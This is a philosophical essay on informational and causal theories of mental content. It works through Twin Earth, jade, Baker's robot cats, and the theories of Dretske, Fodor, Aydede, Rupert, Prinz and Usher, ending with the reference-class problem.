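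If only relevant possibilities matter, a planet that nobody can visit can probably be excluded. But according to Fodor, Dretske holds that in his example of a planet with two kinds of water, H2O and the look-alike XYZ, a symbol learned from one kind refers to both. Suppose a girl learns about water beside a lake of H2O and has never climbed the hill behind it. Her symbol refers to H2O alone if the lake on the other side also contains H2O, but to both liquids if that lake contains XYZ. On this view, the content of her symbol depends on what is available locally, including things that have never affected her.

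The domains distinguished earlier give these results, if the laws of nature allow XYZ:

| Domain | XYZ only on a distant planet | XYZ in the lake over the hill |
|---|---|---|
| Actual history | H2O | H2O |
| Practically reachable | H2O | H2O or XYZ |
| Nearby | H2O | H2O or XYZ, if she might easily have crossed the hill |
| Nomically possible | H2O or XYZ | H2O or XYZ |
| Metaphysically possible | H2O or XYZ | H2O or XYZ |

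Dretske uses plastic spheres to argue that a state need not depend on a feature its causes share only by accident. This makes even the distant planet harder to exclude. On Earth, everything that looks, tastes and behaves like water happens to be H2O. If that is an accident of where Oscar lives, W depends on the liquid being watery, not on its being H2O. To avoid this conclusion, a theorist has to treat the absence of XYZ as one of the fixed conditions under which W carries information, just as an undamaged spring is a fixed condition for a voltmeter.

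Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, argues that Dretske's definition does not settle whether to do this. He uses Dretske's 1986 example of bacteria containing tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards magnetic north, so the bacteria swim down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would poison them. One could say that the position of the magnets carries information about the direction of magnetic north, or of oxygen-free water.

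Dretske chose magnetic north because bacteria moved to the southern hemisphere would follow their magnets up to the surface and die, which shows that the magnets track the field and not the oxygen. But Aydede points out that within the northern hemisphere the link with oxygen holds in many counterfactual cases and is as dependable as a law. For example, a bacterium moved from the Aegean to the Norwegian Sea would still swim towards oxygen-free water.

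He therefore distinguishes two readings of "information". On the *liberal* reading, a theorist holds fixed only the organism's inner workings and varies everything outside it. The magnets then carry information about magnetic north, and W carries information about H2O or XYZ. On the *restricted* reading, the theorist also holds fixed local facts about the surroundings, so the magnets carry information about oxygen-free water and W carries information about H2O. Aydede thinks Dretske's 1981 account was closer to the restricted reading. Dretske's 1983 paper "The Epistemology of Belief" explicitly discusses Twin Earth and, according to Aydede, solves it in a somewhat similar way.

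### Counting only the closest alternatives

Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed a definition that doesn't use a list of relevant possibilities. On their view, x's being F carries information about y's being G if and only if it is non-vacuously true that, if y were not G, x would not have been F. They include "non-vacuously" because, on the usual analysis, a counterfactual about an impossible situation is automatically true. Without that word, every signal would carry the information that 7 is prime, since 7 could not have failed to be prime.

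Suppose Oscar's glass contains H2O and W occurs. Whether W carries information about H2O depends on what would have happened if the glass had not contained H2O. In the closest worlds where it doesn't, somebody left the glass empty or filled it with milk, and W does not occur. A world where the glass contains XYZ is much further away, because somebody would have had to bring the liquid across space or Earth would have had to form differently. W therefore carries information about H2O, and we don't have to stipulate that XYZ is irrelevant.

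This definition also gives a reason to distinguish two versions of the lake case. If the girl's neighbours fetch water from both lakes, then had her cup not contained H2O, it might well have contained XYZ, and her symbol would have occurred anyway, so it carries no information about H2O in particular. But if nobody ever fetches water from the far lake, the cup would more probably have been empty, and her symbol does carry information about H2O. Since she could still walk to the far lake in an hour, a theorist who counts everything within her reach has to count it, whereas Cohen and Meskin's test covers only the closest alternatives to what is in her cup.

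The definition doesn't select a single content on its own. If Oscar's glass had contained neither H2O nor XYZ, W would not have occurred, so W also carries the information that the glass contains H2O or XYZ. The definition still needs something like Dretske's preference for the most specific information. It also inherits the vagueness of similarity between worlds. A world where the glass is empty may obviously be closer than one where it holds XYZ from another planet, but it is less clear whether it is closer than one where the glass holds XYZ from a lake that a careless neighbour might have visited.

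Hilmi Demir has defended conditional probabilities against Cohen and Meskin's proposal. The two approaches differ over chains of signals. Dretske's xerox principle, that information passes along a chain, follows from his requirement of probability 1. Counterfactuals do not always chain. Suppose a float in a water tank lights a lamp when the tank is full, and a caretaker lights the lamp by hand whenever he notices that the tank is low. The float sometimes sticks, but the tank has never yet run low. If the tank were not full, the float would not be up. If the float were not up, the lamp would be off, because in the closest such world the float has stuck in a full tank. Yet if the tank were not full, the lamp would be on, because the caretaker would have lit it.

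On the counterfactual definition, then, the lamp carries information about the float, and the float about the tank, but the lamp does not carry information about the tank. On Dretske's definition, the lamp never carried even the information that the float was up. The caretaker has never had to light the lamp, but he could do so while the float was down, so the probability that the float is up, given that the lamp is lit, is below 1. The counterfactual definition makes it easier to exclude XYZ when Oscar has the liquid in front of him, but it makes mediated contact harder to account for, because each report in a series can satisfy the definition when the whole series does not.

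### Fodor's replies

In one of his answers to the problem of twins, a 1990 footnote that Aydede quotes, Fodor suggests that it matters whether XYZ "really could, not just nomologically possibly could" cause the symbol. His word "water" does not cover XYZ if the nearest XYZ is too far away for him to reach in a lifetime, but it covers both liquids if XYZ is so near that he has missed it only by accident. This agrees with Dretske's verdict on the planet with two kinds of water, and comes close to counting only instances that he could reach in practice.

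In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor says that XYZ, the look-alike liquid in Putnam's original story, is contrary to the laws of nature. If he is right, a theorist can count every liquid those laws allow, however remote, and still conclude that W refers to H2O. The theorist would get the disjunctive content "H2O or XYZ" only by also counting worlds with different laws.

Whether he is right depends on how much like water XYZ has to be. Putnam came to hold that two samples are the same substance if and only if they obey the same laws, and that substances obey different laws because their hidden structures differ. On that view, a liquid with a different structure should behave differently from water in some way. But Putnam's original story requires only that people cannot tell the liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures. XYZ might freeze at a different point or react differently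 with some rare metal, and nobody in 1750 would have known. It is much harder to show that the laws rule out a liquid like that than one that behaves exactly like water.

In *Externalism without Essentialism*, McDowell argues that the appeal to laws also causes trouble for Putnam. In his later work, Putnam rejected metaphysical necessity and applied his test for sameness of substance only to situations with the actual laws. He doubted that a test suited to Twin Earth would "extend handily" to possible worlds in general. McDowell thinks Putnam's original verdict about Twin Earth looks unwarranted once Putnam limits himself to cases the laws allow.

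Fodor allowed that some cases of this type may occur. He mentioned jade, a name that covers two different minerals, and said it is reasonable to treat such cases as accidents. His reason was that the brain processes symbols by their form alone, while psychological laws describe people by what their symbols are about, so form and content must go together reliably. Twins threaten this because their symbols have the same form but different content. If twins are rare, form and content can still go together nearly all the time.

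In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) accept that Fodor may be right that twins are rare, but they find his argument odd. Fodor had promised to describe mechanisms that keep content and form together, and he compared them to the police. A piece of paper that looks like a dollar bill almost always is one, because the police suppress counterfeiting. But as Brook and Stainton read him, Fodor responds to Twin Earth by saying that such cases do not occur here and will not occur in any world with similar laws, which would leave a mechanism with nothing to prevent.

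They also notice that Fodor treats two ideas of information, one causal and one nomic (based on lawful connections), as much the same, and they argue that his explanations work straightforwardly only for the causal one. In the water case, for example, if the content of W depends on what causes it, the absence of XYZ from Earth is enough to exclude XYZ. But if it depends on laws about what would cause W, XYZ can be part of the content even if it exists nowhere in the universe, unless that is impossible under the laws.

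A theory of reference has to give the right result for twins even if they are rare. A psychologist can set aside an unusual patient when she looks for general laws, but the patient's thoughts are still about something. Fodor had earlier considered adding a requirement about actual causal history to his theory, and he had also described a type of content that twins share whatever liquid surrounds them. By 1994 he thought psychology could do without this shared content. If real twins are possible, he needs one of these ideas or something similar to say how the twins differ.

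Aydede puts both liquids on Earth. Two communities live in different parts of a wood, before modern chemistry. One has only H2O and the other has only XYZ, and nobody can travel between them. Aydede assumes that the laws of nature allow both liquids, so Fodor can no longer answer that XYZ is impossible. Fodor would still want to say that the two communities have thoughts about different liquids, but their members differ only in which liquid they can reach.

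### Accepting a disjunctive content

On a *purely informational* theory, the lawful connections that hold now determine a symbol's content, whatever its history. Oscar and his duplicate have the same brains and so the same dispositions, and each would apply W to either liquid. If dispositions determine content, then W refers to H2O or XYZ in both of them, and Aydede thinks that a theorist like Fodor should stop resisting this conclusion.

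Fodor had tried to prevent this with asymmetric dependence. He suggested that Oscar's response to XYZ depends on his response to H2O, because in worlds where Oscar can tell the liquids apart, he uses "water" only for H2O. Aydede objects that Oscar has learned some chemistry in those worlds and so has different dispositions, whereas the question was how his present dispositions depend on one another. If those are held fixed, anything that stopped XYZ from causing W would also stop H2O from causing it. Fodor also says that speakers have a "settled policy" of using "water" for a single kind, but having a policy already requires thoughts with content.

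On Aydede's view, the two communities have disjunctive thoughts, about either liquid, until they discover what their liquids are made of. That discovery changes their dispositions, and with them the content of their symbols. This contradicts Putnam's claim that "water" referred to H2O as much in 1750 as in 1950. If Aydede is right, people in 1750 drank H2O, but their thoughts were about something broader.

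The disjunctive content does much the same work as the type of content that Fodor once thought twins shared. He called it *narrow content* and described it as a function, a rule that takes a setting and gives the referent a symbol would have there. For W the rule would be

Earth → H2O; Twin Earth → XYZ.

Aydede argues that Fodor's purely counterfactual theory instead gives "H2O or XYZ" as the referent of the thinker's symbol on both planets, because it takes no account of where the thinker is. But he thinks this result is useful because it describes what Oscar and his duplicate have in common. Both reach for a glass when thirsty, and one psychological explanation can cover them both. It can also cover Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that comes into existence by chance and has no history. Fodor thought that Swampman could think that water is wet, because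 Swampman has Davidson's dispositions.

Aydede wants to keep the restricted reading. He thinks it is better suited to explaining how a creature navigates and survives in its own surroundings, and that there may be no single notion of content for every purpose. Which local facts to hold fixed would then depend on what someone wanted to explain, but once they had chosen, what a state carried information about would be an objective matter.

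On the disjunctive view, some apparent mistakes are not mistakes. In a standard case that McDowell describes, someone on Earth and his duplicate change places without noticing. The man from Earth points at a glass of XYZ and calls it "water". Putnam's supporters say that he is wrong, and that his duplicate makes the same kind of mistake on Earth. On Aydede's view, neither is wrong. If W refers to every liquid that Oscar cannot tell from water, he can never misapply it to one of them. He can only be wrong about a liquid that he could have told apart from water, such as vodka that he has not yet tasted. That may be acceptable for Oscar, who has no chemists to consult. It is less attractive for someone today who can't tell two metals apart but intends to talk about only one of them. Putnam says that ordinary speakers do this with aluminium and molybdenum, and that they manage it through a *division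 of linguistic labour*, in which most people rely on a few experts to identify the metal.

### Jade

Jade shows what can happen when people can meet both look-alikes. People in China had prized the mineral nephrite for centuries and cared a great deal about whether it was genuine. According to *Contra to Putnam's Twin Earth* (2009), a blog post that refers readers to LaPorte's book *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, a large shipment of jadeite reached China near the end of the eighteenth century. Jadeite looks very similar to nephrite but has an unrelated composition. Chinese buyers noticed it felt different and called it "new jade". People eventually used "jade" for both minerals, and jadeite is now the more valued.

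A disjunctive referent seems right here. Once jadeite had arrived, both minerals belonged to every domain from the practically reachable to the metaphysically possible, and the word "jade" came to cover both. Either mineral could have caused the internal symbol of someone who judged stones only by eye, so a causal theory also gives that symbol a disjunctive referent.

But the jade trade is not a good test of the theory, because the Chinese buyers could tell the stones apart and knowingly called jadeite "jade" anyway. Putnam's astronauts, by contrast, stop using the word "water" for the liquid in Twin Earth's lakes when they learn that it is XYZ. Nothing about what caused the buyers' symbols when they looked at the stones seems to have required them to count jadeite as jade, and they could have decided that it was an imitation.

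The theories also disagree about whether the symbol for jade already referred to jadeite before the ship arrived. If every nomically possible stone counts, it already did for someone who identified jade by eye. If only stones within reach count, it came to refer to jadeite when people could obtain it. The phrase "new jade" fits both accounts, since it could describe a newly discovered kind of jade or a new stone to which people had extended the word.

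According to McDowell's summary, Kripke says that if about half of the original gold samples had been one kind and half another, people might have declared that there were two kinds of gold, or might have dropped the word. The word "jade" came to cover two kinds even though its early samples were nephrite. This suggests that later use can broaden what a word refers to beyond the kind found in its first samples. A theorist who relies on reach could reply to Aydede that the change in what "jade" covers was not absurd, so perhaps other changes of content that follow from wider reach are not absurd either.

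### When travel becomes possible

The problem with that reply is that jadeite changed people's practice when they obtained it, whereas a limit on reach makes a symbol's content change before anything arrives. Suppose that the only path between the two communities in Aydede's wood crosses a mountain pass, which people could walk across but never will because of a strict taboo. Or suppose that they lack the equipment for the crossing, but their descendants will have it in twenty generations. An alien spaceship might even transport them across without warning. Aydede doubts that there is a non-arbitrary rule for sorting these cases.

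Fodor's remark about a lifetime leads to equally strange results. Suppose XYZ exists on a planet five light years away. A ship at one hundredth of the speed of light would take 500 years to get there, so nobody on Earth could reach it. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 50 years, so a ten-year-old girl could arrive at sixty, but her sixty-year-old grandfather would probably die on the way. If content depends on what a person can reach within a lifetime, then with the faster ship the girl's symbol for water covers XYZ and her grandfather's does not, although they drink from the same tap and neither plans to leave home.

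Suppose the grandfather says on Monday, "There is no water on that planet", and he is right because only H2O counts. On Tuesday engineers finish a ship fast enough to take him there alive. If the ship brings XYZ into the domain for his symbol, the same sentence is now false. Neither he nor the planet has changed, and he may not have heard about the ship. It is hard to believe that engineers could make his sentence false by building a ship.

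A defender could compare this with fake barns, but the cases differ. Building fake barns in the next field can deprive a driver of knowledge without changing him or the barn he sees, and many epistemologists accept that result. Unrealised possibilities naturally matter there, because whether someone knows something depends partly on how easily he could have been wrong. The driver still believes the same thing when he loses his knowledge, whereas in the ship case the grandfather would have a different belief on Tuesday and be unable to notice the difference.

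Causal theorists have a better precedent in cases where someone moves from one environment to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* discusses someone who moves from Earth to Twin Earth and eventually means XYZ by "water". It quotes Jane Heal's observation that, during the first few days, he might explain the word by mentioning both last week's bath and the liquid in the glass in front of him. Heal asks when such a switch is complete. A theory based on actual history may have no precise answer either, but on such a theory the change is at least gradual and comes from contact with the new liquid. The grandfather has had no contact with XYZ, and neither has anyone he could have learned from.

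The most serious problem for a limit on reach arises when Putnam's visitors land. They first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets, and correct this when they discover that the local liquid is XYZ. If present reach determines content, "water" came to cover XYZ as soon as the visitors could reach it. A visitor who looks at a lake and says "There's water here" would then be right, and the ship's chemist would be changing the subject when she says that it isn't water. A limit on reach therefore gives Putnam's verdict about Oscar while he stays at home, but no longer gives it once someone is in a position to mistake XYZ for water.

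A theorist could avoid this by counting only what was within reach when each person learned to recognise water. The first crew all learned before the ship existed, so their symbols refer to H2O and the person looking at the lake is wrong. This also prevents the engineers from changing what the grandfather thinks. But it does not help with children born after regular flights begin. A child who has never left Earth or drunk anything but H2O would have a symbol that covers XYZ, because she could have met it while she was learning. If she and her grandfather both looked at the same lake on Twin Earth and judged it to be water, she would be right and he would be wrong.

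A theorist who counts nearby situations can do somewhat better. A ship that only ever carries a few astronauts barely changes what a child on Earth might easily have drunk, so XYZ can stay outside the domain long after people can reach it. If merchants began to import XYZ and her parents might have bought either liquid on any day, XYZ would enter the domain. That change would follow a real change in her surroundings, as it did when jadeite came to China. But it could still happen before she had tasted any XYZ, and the theorist would have to say how likely her parents must be to buy XYZ before her symbol refers to both liquids.

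## Robot cats, and real cats the learner has not met

In the stories about water, nobody on Earth has met the look-alike. Lynne Rudder Baker, one of Fodor's critics, described the reverse case, in which a learner has met only robot cats, so lifelike that she takes them for real ones, and then one day sees a real cat. *On a causal theory of content* (Baker, 1989) presents the case while discussing the attempt to explain beliefs and desires, which are about things, without presupposing aboutness.

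Suppose a girl called Ivy grows up on an estate where the landlord allows robot cats but no live pets. She does not know that the cats are robots. She could have met real cats in a village a mile away, but nobody happened to take her there. Let C be the firing pattern that occurs when she sees a robot cat. When she is six, she sees her first real cat walking along the garden wall, and C occurs.

### What Ivy's symbol could refer to

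C could refer to cats, to robot cats or to both. If it refers to cats, Ivy was wrong for six years, and the animal on the wall is the first thing she has classified correctly. If it refers to robot cats, she was right for six years and is wrong now. If it refers to both, she has been right throughout, but a theorist has to explain why Nell's symbol for dogs does not also cover foxes at dusk.

What C refers to depends on whether the domain is actual history or practical reach. If we ignore for now other occasional causes of C, such as a small dog, and count only the things that Ivy met before the day of the real cat, every cause of C was a robot cat, and Dretske's preference for the most specific information makes C refer to robot cats. If we also count the cats in the village, C refers to both robot cats and real cats, as Oscar's symbol would refer to both water and XYZ if XYZ were within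 his reach. Neither domain makes C refer to real cats alone, because a domain could do that only by leaving out the robots, which are all that Ivy had to learn from.

Asymmetric dependence does not separate cats from robot cats either. Foxes can cause Nell's symbol only at dusk, so a change to her brain could stop foxes from causing it without stopping dogs. Robot cats cause C in any light, and any change to Ivy that stopped them would also stop real cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about jadeite and nephrite in the days when nobody could tell them apart chemically. It adds that under Fodor's conditions a symbol caused by both minerals could not refer to jade either, because the law that jade causes the symbol would fail if the law about one of the minerals failed.

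That last step is doubtful. Fodor's requirement concerns causes that are *not* instances of the kind, and a lump of jadeite is an instance of jade. Similarly, cats and robot cats are both instances of the disjunctive kind *cat or robot cat*, so C can refer to both even though neither response has a one-way dependence on the other. This also fits Fodor's 1990 concession that his word "water" would cover XYZ if he had failed to encounter it only by accident, which is how Ivy missed the village cats.

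If C means "cat or robot cat", the disjunction problem does not return for every symbol. A small dog behind a hedge sometimes causes C, but Ivy can tell small dogs from cats when she sees them clearly. Her response to the dog depends on her response to cats and robot cats, not the other way round. She can therefore still be mistaken when she applies C to a dog, though not when she applies it to a robot cat.

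Ivy's later reaction to the robots is poor evidence of what C referred to when she was six. Suppose that at ten she drops one and a motor falls out. If she says "It was never really a cat", she seems to be correcting an old mistake, which counts against the disjunctive view, since on that view she hadn't made one. But she might just as well say that some cats run on batteries, much as the Chinese buyers came to count jadeite as jade.

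### Requiring contact with the kind

If a theorist relies on what has actually happened, Ivy's encounters select a kind, as with Oscar's water, and the symbol refers to every member of that kind, including a robot cat in a house she has never visited. The theorist therefore does not need to ask which cats she might have met. Real cats are a problem for this theory because Ivy has met none.

Fodor tried a mixed theory of this sort. He kept the laws and their asymmetric dependence but added the condition that instances of the kind must actually have caused some tokenings of the symbol. Oscar's symbol therefore does not refer to XYZ, even if the laws of nature allow that liquid to exist. Likewise, C cannot refer to cats until one walks along the wall, though a single encounter is enough.

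The condition is weaker than it seems, however, because it excludes *cat* but leaves both *robot cat* and *cat or robot cat* as candidates. A robot cat is an instance of the kind *cat or robot cat*, so instances of that kind have been causing C since Ivy was a baby. To exclude the disjunctive kind as well, Fodor would have to require that instances of each kind in the disjunction have caused a tokening of C. C would then refer to robot cats until a real cat appeared, and to both from then on.

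This stronger condition has an awkward consequence when Ivy meets her first real cat. If the tokening of C that the cat causes counts as part of her history, it adds cats to the content of C and so makes itself true. If only earlier tokenings count, she is wrong about the first real cat and right about the second, although she responds to both in the same way and has learned nothing in between.

### Success rates

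Rupert's theory takes more of a thinker's history into account. It holds that a symbol refers to the natural kind whose members have caused it at the highest rate. *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert, 1999) calls this rate the *success rate*. Rupert leaves out encounters that produced no symbol, so a horse that the thinker does not notice does not lower the rate for horses.

If a thinker has never met a member of a kind, the rate works out as 0/0, which is undefined, so Rupert stipulates a rate of 0. Real cats therefore have a rate of 0 for C until Ivy is six, whether they live in the next village or on another continent. Rupert leaves open whether merely possible encounters should sometimes count, but he does not develop the idea.

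The theory also limits reference to natural kinds, which Rupert takes to be the kinds that successful sciences find useful, excluding sciences that already deal with meaning. This restriction keeps a symbol for horses from referring to *horse or cow on a dark night*. We can describe that collection without mentioning minds, as we can the collection of all solid objects that have ever shattered a windscreen, but neither is a natural kind because no science finds it useful.

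Ivy is a problem for the theory because *robot cat* does not look like a natural kind. Suppose she has had a thousand encounters with things that made her think of something. Three hundred were with robot cats, which caused C 270 times. Fifty were with small dogs, which caused it ten times, and 650 were with other things, which hardly ever caused it. Robot cats are not eligible, despite their rate of 90 per cent, and real cats are eligible but have a rate of 0. Dogs have the highest rate among the eligible kinds, at 20 per cent, so the theory implies that C refers to dogs. Rupert cannot reply that 20 per cent is too low, because on his view a rate need only be clearly higher than its rivals.

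He could reply that C is not a symbol for a natural kind, or that this part of his theory does not apply to it. He intends this part for symbols that a child acquires very early, before she has any intentions about what they stand for, and his best candidate is an infant's symbol for *object*. He expects that older children use these early symbols to fix what later ones refer to, and that they can restrict a later symbol to local kinds or to kinds they have dealt with. If Ivy intends C to stand for whatever kind of *animal* she has been stroking, it stands for nothing, since she has been stroking machines, but if she intends it to stand for that kind of *object*, it stands for robot cats.

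The theory works better if the look-alikes are animals. Suppose the estate is full of a marsupial that Ivy cannot tell from a cat. C then refers to the marsupial, since its rate is 90 per cent and the rate for cats is 0. If she later meets many cats and C occurs in nine out of ten of those encounters, the two rates are equal. Rupert allows a "truly disjunctive" extension when two or more kinds have roughly equal rates and every other kind has a much lower one, as with jadeite and nephrite. C would then refer to both animals. This change would result from Ivy's own encounters with cats, not from the opening of a bus route to the village.

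If the look-alikes are robots, however, a year of meeting cats makes C refer only to cats, because robots are ineligible no matter how often she strokes them. Rupert's theory can therefore count every response to a robot as a mistake. This result depends on the theory's list of eligible kinds, since the rates for cats and robots are the same.

Giving unmet kinds a rate of 0 can also make a symbol refer to the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child whom adults often ask, "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" The question reliably makes her think of a pig, whereas real pigs, which she seldom sees, often leave her puzzled. If a question can count as a natural kind of linguistic item, her symbol for pigs refers to the question. The problem is worse for a city child who has never seen a pig, because real pigs get a rate of 0.

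### First causes

Jesse Prinz's theory, proposed in *The duality of content* (2000) and developed in later works, gives decisive weight to a single encounter. On Artiga's account of it in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* (2012), a concept refers to a kind if members of the kind cause the concept, other things being equal, in all the nearby worlds where the thinker has it, and if a member of the kind was what first caused it. Prinz calls this first cause the *incipient cause*, an idea that owes something to Dretske's learning period.

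On its own, Prinz's condition about nearby worlds would give a concept too many referents. It lets a concept of monarch butterflies cover both monarchs and the insects that mimic them. His condition about the concept's first cause is supposed to exclude the mimics. Ivy's robots are mimics too, but one of them was the first thing to cause C. C therefore refers to robot cats, and it still will after she has lived among real cats for fifty years. If a real cat had caused C first, C would refer to cats, and she would have been wrong about every robot since. Artiga makes the same objection about the butterflies, since nothing guarantees that the first insect to cause the concept was a monarch.

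Prinz's condition, like Fodor's, has trouble excluding the disjunctive kind "cat or robot cat". The robot cat that first caused C belongs to this kind as well as to the kind "robot cat", and members of the disjunctive kind would cause C in nearby worlds just as reliably as robot cats would. Prinz needs some further reason to prefer the narrower kind.

Artiga's objections show how much Prinz's theory depends on the first encounter. Suppose somebody forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then uses it for crocodiles for the rest of his life. On Prinz's conditions, he has been wrong about crocodiles all along. Prinz answers that the concept used for crocodiles is a new one. But if the first crocodile starts a new concept, nobody ever misapplies an old one, and if the new concept starts later, it must start with some particular crocodile. Most philosophers would say that the meaning shifts gradually,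 which a theory of first causes cannot allow. Artiga adds that, on this theory, a concept of jade formed without help from experts would refer only to jadeite or only to nephrite, whichever the person met first.

He also gives two cases against the condition about nearby worlds. In one, a freak accident in childhood leaves John unable to distinguish oranges from tangerines. An orange happened to be the first cause of his concept, and in all the nearby worlds he has no accident and applies the concept only to oranges. The theory implies that his concept refers to oranges, though he has always applied it to both fruits. This is a good reason not to determine reference by the abilities a thinker would have had in a more typical life instead of his present ones.

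In the other case, John wins the lottery, cancels a trip to Morocco and goes to China, where he forms a concept of an exotic fruit. In the nearby worlds he does not win, and he forms the concept from a different fruit in Morocco. Artiga concludes that John has no concept of the Chinese fruit. This follows only if the Chinese fruit must actually cause the concept in every nearby world. A weaker condition, that the fruit would cause the concept if John met it, may hold even in worlds where he never goes to China.

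Prinz appealed to nearby worlds partly so that Swampman, the chance duplicate with no past, could think about things. Artiga points out that the condition about first causes rules this out, because nothing has yet caused Swampman's concepts. Fodor's requirement of actual contact also rules it out, and so do Rupert's success rates, which are all 0 for Swampman when he comes into existence.

### One symbol in three populations

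A theorist can use probabilities without limiting herself to Ivy's own past or demanding Dretske's probability of 1. Marius Usher proposed a statistical theory of reference in 2001. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, argues that neuroscientists who study how people recognise faces and objects already rely on such a theory implicitly. On this view, a representation's content is the item in the environment with which it shares the most *mutual information*. In his toy example, the candidates are the distances between a face's eyes and between its ears, and the width of its mouth. Each measurement can take six values with given probabilities, and he calculates how much information a representation shares with each measurement.

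To see how such theories treat Ivy, suppose that C occurs in response to 90 per cent of cats, 90 per cent of robot cats, 20 per cent of small dogs and 1 per cent of other things. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the things she might see are cats, none are robot cats, 5 per cent are small dogs and 65 per cent are other things. By Bayes' theorem,

P(cat | C) = (0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.01) = 0.27 / 0.2865 ≈ 94%.

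If robot cats replace some of the other things, so that they also make up 30 per cent, the denominator rises to 0.5535 and P(cat | C) falls to about 49 per cent. In Ivy's own history, which contains robots but no cats, P(cat | C) is 0, although her brain is the same in all three calculations.

The mutual information between C and a kind K measures how much one learns about whether a thing is a K from whether C occurs. The formula is

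I(C; K) = Σ P(c, k) log₂ [P(c, k) / (P(c) P(k))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of C occurring or not and the thing being a K or not. The result is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Population | P(cat given C) | Information about *cat* | Information about *robot cat* | Information about *cat or robot cat* |
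|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% cats, no robots | 94% | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 30% cats, 30% robots | 49% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| No cats, 30% robots (Ivy's history) | 0% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Mutual information handles ordinary disjunctions well. In the population without robots, C shares 0.61 bits with *cat* but only 0.56 with *cat or small dog*, so small dogs are excluded from what C refers to. The measure does not handle look-alikes well, and *cat or robot cat* has the highest score in the mixed population and ties for the highest in the other two. This happens because C responds to cats and robot cats at the same rate, so once we know that a thing is one or the other, knowing which it is doesn't help predict whether C will occur. Even in the population without cats, *robot cat* and *cat or robot cat* have equal scores, since the two kinds have the same members there.

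Heemskerk holds that a representation's function shortens the list of candidates by limiting its possible contents to those that could help explain some ability, such as recognising a familiar face. He uses Robert Cummins's notion of function, on which a part's function is what it contributes to an ability of the whole system, whatever the part's history. This may help with *cat or small dog*, but it is less clear that it helps with the robots. C makes Ivy hold out her hand to be sniffed and look for somewhere to scratch, which works as well on a robot as on a cat. The function favours *cat* if psychologists describe her ability as recognising cats, but *robot cat* if they describe it as recognising the pets on the estate. They need to know what C is about before they can choose between these descriptions.

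The rate at which cats cause C is 90 per cent in every population that contains any cats, while the chance that a cat caused a given tokening of C ranges from 0 to 94 per cent. Rupert describes this difference in Hartry Field's terms. A correlation runs *world to head* if a cat reliably causes the symbol, and *head to world* if the symbol reliably indicates a cat. Success rates are roughly world to head, so they do not fall when robots move into the neighbourhood. They still depend partly on the population, because the rate will be well below 90 per cent if most of the cats that count are a hundred yards away in fog.

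Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that neither direction of reliability is right for every creature. An animal that is short of food and loses little by chasing the wrong thing needs a symbol that its prey reliably causes. An animal that might be eaten by the wrong thing needs a symbol that reliably indicates prey. Rupert thinks this matters less for people, who usually deliberate between thinking of a thing and acting, so no fixed harm follows from a single tokening. If Godfrey-Smith is right, even fixing the population of instances would not determine what a symbol refers to, because one would also need to know what the creature stood to gain or lose.

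### Choosing the population

The probability that the animal on the wall is a cat depends on whether we count it as a visitor to this garden, as something Ivy will see this year or as one of the cat-shaped things in the country. Statisticians and philosophers call the question of which class to use the *reference-class problem*. Researchers also face it when they choose inputs for testing an AI model. For a theorist of content, it would be circular to answer that the right class is the one containing the things the symbol is about.

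Ruth Millikan offers one way to choose. She restricts natural signs to those that recur locally, so one thing is a sign of another only within a region where the two keep occurring together for a reason. On the estate, cat-shaped things are robots because the landlord forbids live pets and a factory supplies robots instead. In the village, they are animals because cats breed there. So C is a sign of a robot on the estate and a sign of a cat in the village.

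This is better than picking a radius of five miles, because the boundary falls where something in the world changes. It also differs from the limit of what Ivy can reach in practice. It excludes the village cats, though she could have walked to them, and includes a robot in a locked house on the estate that she will never enter. If the estate is the right region for C, the cat on the wall has strayed from the region where its kind belongs, and Ivy is mistaken about it.

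But reasons can operate over regions of different sizes. Suppose the factory supplies robot cats to the whole county, where they are as common as real ones. Then the mixture also recurs for a reason, and across the county C is a sign of a cat or a robot cat. We must decide whether Ivy's region is the estate or the county. The natural reason to pick the estate is that she learned to use C there, but this brings back the question of when her learning ended. Now suppose she had spent her weekdays on the estate and her weekends in the village. We could say that C changed its reference twice a week, or that it referred to both cats and robot cats throughout. The second answer seems much more sensible, but it requires a region that covers both places.

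### Who could have reached a cat

Counting only the instances that someone could practically reach is another way of choosing a population. To apply this limit to Ivy, a theorist has to say who must be able to reach them, with what resources and in how much time. Suppose that cats and robot cats together always make up 30 per cent of the things that count, with the other proportions as before.

| What counts as reachable | Cats | Robot cats | P(cat given C) |
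|---|---|---|---|
| What Ivy can reach alone in the garden at four | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| What she can reach on an afternoon's walk with a parent | 10% | 20% | 31% |
| What the family can reach by car in a weekend | 25% | 5% | 79% |

Each row is a fair reading of "what Ivy could in practice meet". Ivy is four and cannot open the estate gate, but she rarely goes anywhere without an adult, so it would be odd to ignore what adults can do for her. If their help counts, it is hard to say which adults to include. Her parents could drive her to the village. An aunt could bring her a kitten, despite the landlord. So could a stranger, though nobody has asked one. The cat on the wall came to Ivy without any help, so what she could meet cannot depend only on where she can go.

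Cost raises a similar difficulty. A bus fare seems too small to exclude the village cats, and an expedition to watch a rare wildcat seems too expensive for most families. Yet a rich family could afford the expedition, and their child's symbol would then have a different domain from her neighbour's. The deadline also affects the domain, since a limit of an hour would exclude the village cats on most days and a limit of a year would include them. A theorist could investigate Ivy, her parents and the bus timetable completely and still not discover which limit was correct, whereas investigation could reveal the composition of water, which was unknown in 1750.

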